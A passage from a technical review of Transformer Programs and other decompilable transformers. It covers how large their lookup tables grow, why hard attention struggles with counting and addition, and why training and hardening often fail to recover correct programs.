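Default branches avoid this problem because they still cover every input. Friedman and colleagues' conversion procedure makes the most common output in a lookup table the default and lists only the exceptions. It also merges query values that share a key and removes unreachable branches. These steps shortened the best histogram program from 324 lines to 160 and the reversal program from 1,893 to 713. The program for one type of bracket shrank most, from 9,975 lines to 892, probably because its variables had 16 possible values while the input contained only two bracket symbols, so many combinations of values could never occur.

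The savings depend on how repetitive a rule is. In a program for two types of bracket, one head sends 15 of its 16 query values to the same key, so its rule needs only two branches. Another head copies the previous symbol, and its rule still takes 15 branches because almost every position has a different predecessor. Similar heads for longer inputs would get longer code, even though "read the previous position" describes them all.

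Huang and colleagues shorten such rules by replacing whole matrices with named operations. Their library includes "the key equals the query" and "the key is one less than the query", which stay the same length for any vocabulary or input size. The procedure makes a replacement only if the program still behaves enough like the original model. It treats special markers separately, which helps because learned rules are often irregular for those markers. In one of Friedman and colleagues' counting programs, a head matches each digit with itself but matches the start marker with padding.

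No operation in the library fitted the main attention matrix in Huang and colleagues' sorting program, so they had to interpret the matrix from a picture of its entries. The picture showed that each number attends most strongly to numbers slightly larger than itself. This method is practical for a small set of integers, but not for a matrix with 2.5 billion entries.

### Sparse rules and formulas

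*ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) presents a programming language and compiler that replace full lookup tables with sparse rules. Each rule lists only the conditions that matter and the change to make when they hold. If no rule applies, the variable keeps its value. For example, a full table for checking whether a five-letter string is in a dictionary of 10,000 words would need a row for each of the 26⁵ (about 12 million) possible strings, whereas one rule per word is enough.

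Shaw and colleagues wrote a program for SCAN, a benchmark that involves translating commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. The program's variables have more than 10⁶⁰ possible combinations, but its feed-forward layers need fewer than 2,000 hidden units. In exchange, the program needs many small steps, with the longest commands taking up to 512 layers.

People wrote these rules by hand, and training may not produce similar ones. Shaw and colleagues compared two programs that decide whether a string has an odd or even number of ones. One has 7 rules and processes one position per layer, while the other has 31 rules but counts all the ones in a single layer. Transformers that learned the task from examples behaved more like the second program, so at least in this case, training seems to have led to fewer layers rather than fewer rules. A decompilable transformer would probably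 learn sparse tables only if training explicitly encouraged them.

Zhang and colleagues use ordinary numbers as variables, which removes the factor of *k*, so the width of the residual stream depends only on the number of variables. Most modules read two numbers, and a fitted formula such as 2*a* + *b* is equally short for ten possible inputs or ten million. For attention, the conversion procedure tests whether a head always reads from a fixed distance back, or always picks the largest or smallest number in a recent window. The design suits symbols that behave like numbers, and Zhang and colleagues tested it only on algorithmic tasks. Words have no natural numerical order, so a formula over numbers assigned to words would usually be meaningless.

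### How many rules real text might need

The closest measurement for real text comes from an ordinary language model, the smallest GPT-2, which Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) studied in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*. They used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break down a model's internal state into a few active features from a large dictionary. A feature might respond to Canadian cities, for example. They then used rules about pairs of input features to try to predict when each feature in an attention head's output would be active. One rule might be that a Canadian city followed later by "speaks" makes "English" more likely.

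The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the dictionary's size, just as a matching rule grows with the square of *k*. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues narrowed the possible pairs down to 10,000 candidates for each output feature and ranked them by importance. They found that about 100 rules described most features well. Features in higher layers needed more rules, and the rules predicted them less accurately.

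This is encouraging because it suggests that a head processing real text may use only a tiny part of its possible table. But at 100 rules per feature, a head with 1,000 output features would need about 100,000 rules, and the smallest GPT-2 has 144 heads. The test was also fairly easy, because the rules only had to separate the 100 passages that activated a feature most strongly from 100 random passages that didn't activate it at all. They didn't have to predict how active the feature was or deal with passages that activated it weakly.

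Simple pair rules also leave out part of what the heads do. In the first layer alone, more than a quarter of the features involved suppression rules, in which one word cancels the effect of another. A few features depended on whether one pattern occurred more often than another. An exact program would have to include all these interactions.

Nobody appears to have counted how many table rows a decompilable transformer uses on real text. It is also unclear how much a learned codebook, which replaces each internal state with the nearest entry from a fixed list, would shrink the tables.

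## Why counting, arithmetic and continuous values are hard to represent

An attention head that reads from a single position can't count, average or take a majority vote. Transformer Programs therefore add numerical heads that sum whole numbers. This makes counting exact, but the number of possible totals grows with every layer, and so do the tables that list them. Arithmetic is harder. The best learned program for adding one- and two-digit numbers gets almost a quarter of its sums wrong. Two later designs allow real numbers, but both make it harder to list everything a module can do.

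### Why a pointing head cannot take a vote

Suppose a program has to decide whether a string of ones and zeros contains more ones than zeros. A categorical head can search for a 1, but it reads from only one position even if several match. Its output is the same whether the string contains one 1 or fifteen, so the program can tell from it that a 1 exists but not how many there are.

More heads and layers let the network combine several readings, but this doesn't work for strings of every length. Hahn proved in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (2019) that, for any given hard-attention transformer, fixing some symbols in a long string can make the output depend on only a limited number of the others. Parity (whether the number of ones is even) changes whenever any one symbol flips, so the network must get it wrong for some strings.

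*Formal Language Recognition by Hard Attention Transformers* (Hao, Angluin and Frank, 2022) extended the result to majority. It proved that hard-attention transformers can recognise only patterns in AC⁰, the class of patterns that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can recognise with a fixed depth and a size that grows no faster than some power of the input length. Parity and majority are both outside AC⁰.

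A transformer can compute majority if a head averages the values at all the positions that tie for the best match, as Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith showed in *Saturated Transformers are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits* (2021). One head attends equally to every position, which gives the share of ones, and a classifier checks whether that share is above half. They also found that one-layer transformers can learn the task from examples.

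Hard attention is better suited to searching than to counting. For example, Hao and colleagues describe a network with two layers and one head that recognises palindromes. The first layer compares each symbol with the one in the mirrored position and marks any mismatch, and the second layer looks for a mark. A single mismatch shows that the string is not a palindrome, so the network doesn't need to count.

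These theorems concern inputs of unlimited length. On inputs of at most 16 tokens, a program with enough heads and large enough tables can compute any function. *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (2023) notes that ordinary transformers also fail to learn parity, although suitable weights exist, so the parity result matters less in practice. Ordinary transformers do learn majority, so being unable to compute it is a clearer loss.

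Friedman and colleagues avoid the problem in their text classifiers by averaging the final variables of all the words and passing the result to the classifier. This lets evidence from many words add up, but only at that last step.

### How numerical attention counts

Numerical attention lets a program add up values in earlier layers as well. Like a categorical head, a numerical head compares two categorical variables using a matching rule, but it then adds the values at every matching position. Every position also starts with a variable that always equals 1. If the rule matches each symbol with itself and the head adds up this variable, the result is the number of times the symbol occurs. If nothing matches, the head writes 0.

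Attention heads in an ordinary transformer take averages instead of sums. *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) points out that repeating an input doubles every count but leaves every average unchanged. A layer that only averages therefore can't count without some information about position. An ordinary transformer can reproduce a numerical head, but only with a feed-forward layer after the attention head to recover the count.

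Friedman and colleagues allow only whole numbers with a known maximum, so that the conversion procedure can list every possible input to a lookup table. With inputs of up to *N* tokens, a head in the first layer produces a number from 0 to *N*. A head in the second layer can add up *N* of these counts, so its maximum is *N*², and by the same reasoning the maximum in the third layer is *N*³. Given seven copies of the same symbol, one of the histogram programs that Lee and colleagues trained counts 7 at each position and then adds the counts to get 49.

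A module that reads two of these numbers needs a row for every pair of values. The table shows how many rows it needs if both numbers come from the same layer.

| Longest input, *N* | Numbers from layer 1 | Numbers from layer 2 | Numbers from layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 81 | 4,225 | 263,169 |
| 16 | 289 | 66,049 | 16.8 million |
| 64 | 4,225 | 16.8 million | 69 billion |
| 1,024 | 1.05 million | 1.1 trillion | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ |

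Many of these rows can never occur. When a program counts a symbol and then sums that count over all copies of the symbol, as in the example above, the result is always a square number. For *N* = 16, only 17 of the 257 values in the range are possible. The conversion procedure uses only the range, so it lists all 257.

Some tables can also be written in a few lines. In one of Friedman and colleagues' double histogram programs, a module reads a count and returns 4 if the count is 0 or 1, and 0 otherwise. That rule is just as short for any input length.

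### What happens without numerical variables

Friedman and colleagues measured how much numerical attention contributes by retraining their programs with only categorical heads and modules. They searched over the same model sizes and again reported token accuracy.

| Task | With numerical variables | Categorical variables only |
|---|---|---|
| Histogram | 100.00% | 83.20% |
| Double histogram | 98.40% | 55.89% |
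| Frequency ranking | 75.69% | 64.13% |
| Reversal | 99.79% | 99.75% |
| Sorting | 99.83% | 99.99% |
| Brackets, one type | 99.30% | 99.43% |
| Brackets, two types | 99.09% | 99.17% |

Accuracy drops on the three tasks that depend on counting and hardly changes on the others, including bracket checking. The bracket results are consistent with the theory, even though the natural way to check brackets is to count how many are still open. Hao and colleagues show that hard attention can't check brackets nested arbitrarily deep, but they also cite a proof that it can do so up to a fixed depth. Inputs of 16 tokens keep the nesting shallow.

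Frequency ranking is still inaccurate with numerical attention, partly because a program can give the wrong answer even when its counts are correct. For each possible answer, the classifier multiplies every count by a learned weight and adds the results to that answer's score. This can find the most common symbol if each symbol's score rises with its own count. The second most common symbol has neither the highest nor the lowest count, so a program needs further steps to find it.

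Lee and colleagues traced why one program ranked the symbols in 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4 as 4, 4, 1 instead of 4, 3, 1. The program correctly counted four 4s. Before it used this count, 3 scored slightly higher than 4 for second place, at 15.894 to 15.797. Using the count lowered the score for 3 by 8.584 but the score for 4 by only 1.445. A larger program trained on more examples with ties also counted correctly on this input but still gave a wrong answer.

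### Counting with a large vocabulary

Counting gets harder for ordinary transformers as the vocabulary grows. Yehudai and colleagues studied a task in which the model outputs how many times the last token appears in the input. The difficulty depends on the width of the token vectors, *d*, relative to the vocabulary size, *m*.

If the width *d* is at least the vocabulary size *m*, every token can have a separate direction. A head that attends equally to all positions then produces a histogram of the whole input, and a feed-forward layer picks out the relevant entry. If *d* is smaller than *m*, some vectors must overlap, so occurrences of one token change another's count. Once *m* is at least 2*d*, the method's error on some inputs grows with the square root of the input length, whichever vectors the designer chooses.

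Another method uses much narrower vectors, whose width needs to grow only with the logarithm of *m*. The last token attends only to copies of itself, so if there are *c* copies, each receives a weight of 1/*c*. A feed-forward layer must then convert 1/*c* to *c*. This takes great precision for large counts, since 1/50 and 1/51 differ by only 0.0004. Yehudai and colleagues prove that the feed-forward layer's width has to grow in proportion to the length of the input.

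They also showed that a one-layer model can compute the count of the most frequent token only if the product of its width, number of heads and bits of precision grows at least in proportion to *m* or the input length, whichever is smaller. The proof uses inputs whose first half lists one set of tokens and whose second half lists another. The highest count is 2 if the sets share a token and 1 if they don't, so the model has to compare two whole sets, and all its information about the first set has to pass through its attention heads.

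Their result for deeper models is weaker. It requires the output to respond more steeply to small changes in the input as the vocabulary grows, but the vocabulary size *m* enters the formula only as *m* to the power of 1/*d*, where *d* is the model's width. For the smallest GPT-2, with a width of 768 and about 50,000 tokens, that factor is 1.014, so the bound hardly restricts models of realistic width.

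Yehudai and colleagues trained transformers with widths of 16, 32 and 64 on inputs of 50 to 200 tokens and vocabularies of 16 to 512. The error rose steadily with the vocabulary size. Once the vocabulary was well above the width, the models did no better than always guessing the average count. With wider vectors, more layers or more heads, this happened at larger vocabularies. The paper describes a sharp transition where the width *d* equals the vocabulary size *m*, but a steady rise in error fits that theory only loosely. Four pretrained language models with 2 to 4 billion parameters also miscounted more often on longer inputs. These were small models from 2024 that had to answer immediately, so their results are weak evidence about the best current models.

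Transformer Programs for synthetic tasks avoid this problem because they represent each token as a single variable with a separate digit for every value. Their numerical heads also add up matches directly, so they don't have to convert 1/*c*. However, this design requires a wider residual stream and larger matching rules.

With factored embeddings, a numerical head again can't count exactly, because it matches only one variable and counts every word that shares that variable's value. If the input contains words with the codes (3, 5), (3, 8) and (1, 5), a head counting copies of (3, 5) gets 2 whichever variable it matches, but the correct answer is 1. This doesn't affect the name tagger, because Friedman and colleagues gave it only categorical heads.

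### Why "less than" is awkward

The usual RASP method for sorting depends on "less than" comparisons, which one-key matching rules can't express directly. The method finds each number's place in the sorted list by counting how many others are smaller. In the list 5, 2, 7, only one number is smaller than 5, so 5 comes second.

With one-key rules, a program would need one numerical head to count numbers exactly one smaller, another to count those two smaller, and so on, for a total of *k* − 1 heads for *k* values. It would then have to add their results.

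Learned programs seem to use shortcuts instead. Friedman and colleagues examined a two-layer sorting program with four heads per layer that was more than 99% accurate. At early positions in the answer, one of its heads searches the input for a 1, and at later positions it searches for a 4. Finding a 1 makes the program more likely to output 1 in the first two positions, and finding a 4 makes it more likely to output 4 in positions three to six.

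With enough hints of this kind, a model can sort short lists of a few symbols. But the hints depend on particular symbols and positions, so a larger vocabulary or longer lists would need many more of them. This may be one reason sorting accuracy fell to 81.8% when vocabulary size and list length both doubled.

### How a program can add two numbers

To add two numbers, a program has to work out which columns receive a carry. A column whose digits sum to 10 or more generates a carry. A column that sums to 8 or less blocks one, because its total stays below 10 even if a carry arrives. A column that sums to exactly 9 passes on whatever it receives. Here is 345 + 655:

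| | Hundreds | Tens | Units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 3 + 6 | 4 + 5 | 5 + 5 |
| Sum of the digits | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| Effect | Passes | Passes | Generates |
| Carry received | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Digit in the answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The hundreds column carries into a new column, so the answer is 1,000. With 344 instead of 345, no column produces a carry and the answer is 999, so changing the last digit by one changes every digit of the answer.

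*Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) argues that addition is difficult for neural networks because carries make the answer jump, and networks learn smooth functions more easily. The number of places where a carry can change the answer grows with the number of digits. A lookup table can represent these jumps exactly, but a Transformer Program still has to learn its tables by gradual adjustment.

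In Lee and colleagues' reference program, the first layer brings together the digits in each column and determines whether the column generates, blocks or passes a carry. The next *n* layers move the carries along, where *n* is the number of digits, and a final layer combines them with the column sums. The program therefore needs *n* + 2 layers with one categorical head each, which is four layers for two-digit numbers and 22 for 20-digit numbers. Both numbers must have exactly *n* digits, padded with leading zeros if necessary.

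A much shallower program is probably possible. Addition is in AC⁰, so the theorems on hard attention don't rule it out. Whether a column receives a carry depends only on whether the nearest lower column that doesn't pass a carry along generates one or blocks it. Categorical heads already read from the nearest match, so a single head could find that column, however many digits there are.

This would require writing the numbers with the units digit first and letting each head read only earlier positions. A lookup table would mark which columns pass along a carry. If every lower column does, the head would find no match and read the start marker, which would mean no carry. The program might need only three or four layers for numbers of any length, but its position rules would still grow with the number of digits.

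### What trained addition programs learn

Training has not produced a correct program of either kind, even for two-digit numbers. Lee and colleagues' selected baseline got 2.73% of sums completely right. They then changed the training data so that 55% of the examples added two two-digit numbers, requested 50,000 examples instead of 20,000, and raised the cardinality from 13 to 16. With the same number of layers, heads and modules, the score rose to 58.48%. The best final program, with 24 heads per layer instead of 16 and eight modules instead of two, reached 76.30%. For addition with hints, the corresponding scores were 39.66%, 65.20% and 84.22%. Several things changed at each step, so it is unclear how much each one helped.

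A shortage of examples is unlikely to explain the remaining errors. Only 110 strings of one or two digits exist, so at most 12,100 sums are possible, and 50,000 random examples would cover most of them. The final program got almost a quarter of its test sums wrong, even though most of the test sums had probably appeared in its training data.

Some of its mistakes are basic. For 19 + 22, it answers 31 instead of 41, the result of ignoring the carry from the units column. Lee and colleagues also found an error on an input of length four, which has room for only two one-digit numbers.

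The final program for addition with hints answers 107 for 9 + 99 instead of 108. The hints are letters that label each number's digits from the left, so they may not help much with lining up the columns. In 9 + 99, the letter "a" marks the units digit of the first number but the tens digit of the second.

Models lose some accuracy when their blended choices become single ones. One soft model got 90.50% of sums right during training, but the program extracted from it at that point got only 14.16% right.

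### Adding positions to numbers

Fractions and measurements don't fit a system of bounded whole numbers. Friedman and colleagues considered letting programs learn their own numerical inputs, but warned that this might make it impossible to convert a module by listing all its inputs.

Lai-Dang and colleagues made some progress on this with position-aware numerical attention. Their heads still use categorical queries and keys, but each position's value includes learned and fixed codes for that position. The sum can be a fraction, and equal numbers at different positions can contribute different amounts.

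Lookup tables could become much larger if every position contributes a different amount to a total. An ordinary count over *N* positions has *N* + 1 possible values, because it doesn't matter which positions matched. With different contributions, each set of matching positions can give a different total, and there are 2 to the power of *N* such sets, or 256 for eight positions, 65,536 for 16 and about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ for 64.

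The measured benefit is small. Lai-Dang and colleagues trained frequency-ranking programs with and without each of their three changes. The table isolates the effect of position-aware attention.

| Other changes in use | Ordinary numerical attention | Position-aware attention |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.44% | 76.26% |
| New categorical attention | 77.34% | 78.62% |
| New training method | 73.61% | 75.01% |
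| Both | 78.25% | 80.80% |

Position-aware attention made almost no difference on its own, but it added about 2.6 points when combined with both other changes. Random starting weights can account for part of this. Lee and colleagues trained the original design on the same task from five sets of starting weights, and the scores differed by up to 1.5 points.

### A transformer that computes with ordinary numbers

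Zhang and colleagues' Discrete Transformer represents every variable as an ordinary number. Attention heads only move these numbers between positions, and small feed-forward modules do the arithmetic. The final answer is a weighted sum of the variables. Because each head must compare single numbers, the network first expands the query and key into longer vectors, then adds a learned preference for certain distances between positions.

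After training, an automated search called symbolic regression finds a formula for each module. For the parity of the last two bits, *a* and *b*, the extracted program simplifies to *a* + *b* − 2*ab*, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. For the larger of two numbers, the program returns *b* plus the amount by which *a* exceeds *b*, if any. A categorical program would need a table for each of these functions.

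Zhang and colleagues tested 29 tasks, 24 with whole-number answers and five with continuous ones. The extracted programs reached an accuracy of 1.00, after rounding, on 20 of the 24. On the other four, they scored 0.99 for binary addition, 0.98 for balanced brackets, 0.67 for dividing a binary number by three and 0.02 for simulating magnetic motion. MIPS, an earlier method based on recurrent networks, solved 21 of the 24, including binary addition, but it can't handle continuous values. On the five continuous tasks, which included a moving average and a damped oscillator, the extracted programs' typical error was below 0.01.

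These scores come from a favourable selection of tasks. Zhang and colleagues left out tasks whose rules don't fit the operators in their formula search, such as recognising palindromes, which hard attention can do with two layers.

These tasks also require little model capacity. Zhang and colleagues varied the network size on three of them, with up to four layers of eight heads and eight modules each. Adding the last two numbers requires one head to fetch the earlier number. Parity of the last two bits requires a head and a module, and simulating a spring requires two heads. Every model above these minimums produced a working program, but the programs grew from as few as 22 lines to more than 120 as extra heads and modules performed redundant computations. A penalty on the output weights shortened three of the longer programs from 78 lines to 22, from 85 to 42, and from 96 to 34.

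The number of inputs per module mattered more. In a small two-layer model, modules with two inputs failed on the parity of three bits, while modules with three inputs solved it. The failure looks like a training problem, because two inputs should be enough if the first layer combines two bits and the second adds the third. Giving every module four inputs made the formulas for two other tasks less accurate, so it is not a general solution.

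The programs for running totals and running parity succeed despite the limits of hard attention because they produce one answer at a time and can read their previous answers, so they don't have to process the whole input at once. The program for running totals adds the next input to the last total. It finds that input by looking back exactly nine positions, which works because every training sequence had ten inputs followed by the answers. With 20 inputs, the right number would be 19 positions back, so the extracted program would read the wrong one.

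Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that combining information from many positions may require more layers as inputs get longer. When they added a task of averaging all the numbers so far, they kept soft attention for it and treated averaging as an extra operation. The extracted program was accurate, with a typical error of about 0.0003, but its attention head no longer attended to a single position.

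## Why training fails to find programs as layers and heads are added

Training often fails to find correct programs that the architecture can represent. For string reversal, Friedman and colleagues had to set almost all of the attention in a known solution by hand before training could find the rest. Adding layers, heads or data doesn't reliably help. A model that solves a task by blending several options during training can also lose much of its accuracy when each blend is replaced by a single choice. The size of this drop varies widely with the random starting weights.

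### How many settings a model has

With *m* variables to choose from, a categorical head has *m*³ × *k*^*k* possible settings. The *k*^*k* factor comes from the matching rule and is about 17 million when *k* = 8 and about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ when *k* = 16.

Heads in later layers have more variables to choose from. In a model with eight heads per layer and no feed-forward modules, heads in the first layer choose from two variables, those in the second from 10 and those in the third from 18. The number of ways to choose three variables therefore rises from 8 to 1,000 to 5,832. The table shows the total number of settings for models that have only categorical heads.

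| Layers | Heads per layer | Settings when *k* = 8 | Settings when *k* = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.3 × 10⁸ | 1.5 × 10²⁰ |
| 2 | 1 | 6 × 10¹⁶ | 7 × 10⁴⁰ |
| 3 | 4 | about 10¹¹² | about 10²⁵⁶ |
| 3 | 8 | about 10²³⁵ | about 10⁵²⁴ |

There are fewer distinct programs than settings, because swapping two heads in the same layer changes nothing and some rows of a matching rule are never used. Most of the growth comes from the matching rules. In the largest model in the table, they contribute a factor of about 10⁴⁶², compared with 10⁶¹ for the choice of variables.

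The huge number of settings makes training hard because finished Transformer Programs have no small steps between them. If a head switches from reading tokens to reading positions, everything it copies changes at once. An ordinary transformer has even more settings, but gradient descent can improve it step by step because a small change to one weight usually changes the output only slightly.

### How training searches through them

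Friedman and colleagues use Gumbel-Softmax to create small steps. For each choice, the model keeps an adjustable score *z*ᵢ for every option *i*. At each training step, it adds a random number *g*ᵢ to each score, divides the results by the temperature *τ*, and converts them into weights that add up to one, with each weight proportional to exp((*z*ᵢ + *g*ᵢ)/*τ*).

Suppose two options have scores of 2 and 1. Without the random numbers, the first gets 58% of the weight at a temperature of 3, 73% at 1 and more than 99.99% at 0.1. With them, the second option gets more weight than the first in about 27% of training steps, whatever the temperature. A low temperature therefore puts nearly all the weight in each sample on one option, but that option can change from step to step. The same option is chosen consistently only if training pushes the scores further apart.

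In the standard schedule, the temperature falls from 3.0 to 0.01 over 250 epochs (passes through the training data), or about 2.3% per epoch. It drops below 1 after about 48 epochs and below 0.1 after about 149.

During training, heads also spread their attention across positions instead of choosing one. In the published formula, a matching position scores at most 1 and the others score 0. At a temperature of 3, ignoring the random numbers, a single match among eight positions gets at most 17% of the attention, and each of the others gets about 12%. Early in training, even a head with the right variables and matching rule therefore nearly averages the whole input.

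The model draws one random sample of all these choices at each step, so the training signal for one head depends on what the other heads happened to read in that step. Extra heads and layers add more of this noise. A later head also gains nothing from reading an earlier one until the earlier one computes something useful, but the earlier head gets little signal to do so until something reads it. These effects probably make deeper programs harder to find, although no published experiment separates them.

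### A reversal program that training doesn't find

Friedman and colleagues studied this problem with a short program, adapted from RASP, that reverses strings of any length. It needs two layers with one head each:

1. The first head copies the position of the end marker to every position.
2. A feed-forward module subtracts the current position from that number.
3. The second head looks for the position with the resulting number and copies its token.

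For the string "abc", the program works like this:

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | start | a | b | c | end |
| Position of the end marker | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Difference | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Token copied by the second head | – | c | b | a | – |

They trained a two-layer model on reversal with a vocabulary of 16 and inputs of up to 16 tokens. In some runs, they chose starting values that matched this program for the two matching rules and for the variables that each head and the module read. The module's internal weights and the classifier always started at random. The table shows token accuracy after 100 epochs for three runs of each version.

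| Parts that started at random | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 23.2% | 23.6% | 24.1% |
| Only the module's internal weights and the classifier | 99.9% | 99.9% | 80.8% |
| Those, plus the variables the module reads | 95.1% | 94.1% | 95.3% |
| Those, plus the first head's matching rule | 99.1% | 83.9% | 78.2% |
| Those, plus the variables the first head reads | 35.5% | 44.1% | 41.8% |
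| Those, plus the second head's matching rule | 37.9% | 40.3% | 18.5% |
| Those, plus the variables the second head reads | 17.1% | 13.7% | 20.2% |

In the last five rows, "those" means the module's internal weights and the classifier.

Training can usually learn the feed-forward part once the attention is in place. Friedman and colleagues conclude that training fails if even one attention component starts at random. Their conclusion is slightly too strong for the first head's matching rule, since one run that started with that rule at random reached 99.1%. That rule is the simplest, because every row has the same key, the end marker.

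The last row shows that the number of settings can't fully explain the failure. With one head and one module in the first layer, the second head has four variables to choose from: the token, the position, the first head's output and the module's output. This gives only 4³ = 64 combinations, few enough to try one by one. Everything else about the attention started correct, but accuracy ended up lower than when everything started at random.

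Training probably fails here because the second head and the module depend on each other. The module's output is useless until its weights learn to subtract, and those weights get little useful signal unless the second head reads the output. Tokens and positions carry some information from the first training step, so the head may learn to read those instead.

The second head's matching rule has a similar problem, because the module's output values are arbitrary labels. If the module writes 7 to mean "copy from position 3", row 7 of the rule must point to position 3. Any code that gives each position its own label will work, and with 16 values there are 16! (about 2 × 10¹³) such codes. Setting the rule by hand fixes the code in advance, so the module only has to learn it. When the rule and the module both start at random, different rows can move toward incompatible codes. Friedman and colleagues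 offer a more general explanation, that attention layers may be more likely to get stuck in local minima, where every small change makes the result worse.

This was a small experiment on one task, with three runs per version and shorter training than usual. The two-layer model also had no spare heads. In the scaling tests, Friedman and colleagues' larger models reached 48.2% on the same version of reversal from random starts. The extra capacity probably helped, but it didn't produce a working program.

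### Larger models and more data

Extra heads give training more chances to start near something useful. When Oosterlaar and colleagues searched a wider range of model sizes, extra heads improved accuracy more often than not. Extra layers made little difference except on frequency ranking. On the smallest version of sorting, one layer was enough for a perfect score.

Lee and colleagues tested whether bracket checking needed more layers. Their reference programs for this task have six layers, but their main set of models had at most four. They trained six-layer models with 16 heads and eight modules per layer, and compared them with the best of the smaller models. The table shows sequence accuracy.

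| Task | Best smaller model | Five six-layer runs, best to worst |
|---|---|---|
| One type of bracket | 98.60% (four layers) | 97.55%, 97.20%, 96.05%, 94.95%, 90.15% |
| Two types of bracket | 95.75% (two layers) | 96.50%, 91.70%, 86.50%, 84.40%, 81.90% |

Only one of the ten six-layer runs beat the smaller models, by 0.75 percentage points, or 15 of the 2,000 test strings. The comparison favors the smaller models because, for each task, Lee and colleagues selected the best of 240 runs but trained only five six-layer models. Still, the extra layers didn't make a correct program easy to find.

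The six-layer models had more than enough heads for the reference programs, which use three per layer for one type of bracket and five for two types. But Lee and colleagues warn that matching the number of layers and heads isn't sufficient. The modules also need enough inputs and internal width, and the variables need enough possible values. So the experiment can't show that these models could have represented the reference programs exactly.

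Ordinary transformers can have the same trouble. Shaw and colleagues had a correct program for SCAN, the command-translation benchmark, that takes up to 512 layers. They also trained transformers on SCAN examples, with up to 256 layers each in the encoder, which reads the command, and the decoder, which writes the actions. All of them did poorly on the harder test sets, and adding layers didn't help.

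The effect of more data depends on the task and the experiment. When Lee and colleagues raised the number of requested examples for frequency ranking from 20,000 to 50,000, average token accuracy fell from 81.8% to 69.2%. All five runs with more data scored below all five runs with less, so random starting weights are unlikely to explain the drop. Too little training is also an unlikely cause, because the number of epochs stayed the same and the model therefore received about 2.5 times as many updates.

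Sochirca and colleagues saw no such drop on the smallest version of frequency ranking, where their accuracy stayed between 79% and 82% as they increased the data from 5,000 to 100,000 examples. They used a smaller model, with three layers of eight heads instead of four layers of 16, so the drop may depend on model size or on another difference in the setup. On the largest version of double histogram, however, their accuracy rose from 66% with 5,000 examples to 71%, then fell to 47% with 100,000.

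### Accuracy lost when blended choices harden

A soft model can solve a task in a way that depends on mixing variables. For example, if a head reads 60% of one variable and 40% of another, later layers can learn to use that mixture. The hard model keeps only the first variable, so the later layers receive an input they were never trained on.

The addition model was 71 epochs into a 500-epoch run when its accuracy fell from 90.50% to 14.16% on extraction. The two scores were computed by different code, but this is unlikely to explain the gap, because the code that scored the extracted program ignored filler symbols, which should have made a complete answer easier to get right.

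On the standard schedule, stretched to 500 epochs, the temperature at that point would still have been about 1.3. By the same calculation as before, a single matching position in a six-token input would get at most 30% of a head's attention. A single head in the soft model could therefore combine information from several positions, which hard attention can't do. The model may have solved addition in a way that an extracted program of the same size can't reproduce.

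Training for the full 500 epochs gave a final sequence accuracy of 56.12%. Gradual narrowing therefore preserved much more accuracy than hardening everything at epoch 71, but the result was still 34 points below the soft peak. Peak soft accuracy was also a poor predictor of the final result, as the run with the best final score in this experiment, 69.60%, did not have the highest soft accuracy.

It's unclear whether slower or faster narrowing is better. The best addition program Lee and colleagues found, with 76.30% sequence accuracy, came from a model of the same size trained for only 150 epochs, but other settings may also have differed between the two experiments.

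The loss may also grow with the number of heads. The addition model had four layers with 24 heads each. If *k* was 16, as in Lee and colleagues' other improved addition models, each head had three variables and 16 rows to harden, which makes 96 × 19 = 1,824 choices across all the heads. If hardening each choice had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking the program, the program would have a 16% chance of still working at the end. This is only an illustration, because in practice some choices matter much more than others and many don't matter at all.

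The double histogram task gives the best evidence that the problem is training rather than the architecture. Lee and colleagues trained five models with four layers of 16 heads, using extra examples with large counts. All five soft models reached a sequence accuracy above 99.89%, but after their choices hardened, the final programs scored 100.00%, 96.90%, 92.10%, 77.28% and 32.01%. One run found a program that gets every test string right, so the architecture can express one, but the other four runs did not find one with the same training recipe.

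Differentiable logic-gate networks, which Friedman and colleagues list among related methods, also go through this step. During training, each node is a blend of logical operations such as AND and OR, and afterwards it has to become just one of them. If a node relied on the blend, its output can then change, for the same reason an attention head's can.

### Trying again from different starting weights

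Training a small model takes minutes, so one response to an unlucky start is to train it again. This works if a reasonable share of runs succeed. With a success rate of one in five, as in the double histogram experiment, ten runs would have an 89% chance of producing at least one program as good as the best one from that experiment.

The success rate can be much lower, even on tasks that look solved. Lee and colleagues tested sorting programs on all 19,530 possible inputs at the smallest size. Five runs with ordinary training data produced programs that got between 4 and 20 inputs wrong. To remove these errors, they tried six mixtures of training data, each from five random starts, but only one of the 30 resulting models sorted every input correctly.

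The additional examples often increased the number of errors. Three of the mixtures added lists in which one number occurs many times, because the earlier programs had failed on some such lists. The average number of errors rose from 11 to between 48 and 230, depending on the share of added examples. Lee and colleagues' analysis suggested that repeated difficult examples had replaced a variety of ordinary ones.

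The training mixture that produced the one correct model kept more of the ordinary examples, but a second model trained on it got 68 inputs wrong. When Lee and colleagues increased the share of difficult examples and trained again from the correct model's starting weights, the resulting model made 14 errors. Finding one correct program therefore didn't give them a reliable way to find another.

Histogram was much easier to fix. After Lee and colleagues added examples with large counts, all five runs produced models that answered every possible input correctly. The task needs only one layer and one head, so few parts have to be learned together.

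Repeated runs become less useful as the success rate falls. If one run in 30 succeeds, about 100 runs are needed for a 97% chance of at least one success. On reversal with 16 symbols and 16 positions, none of the published runs from random starts came close to a correct program, so the success rate can't be estimated from them.

### Changing how choices narrow

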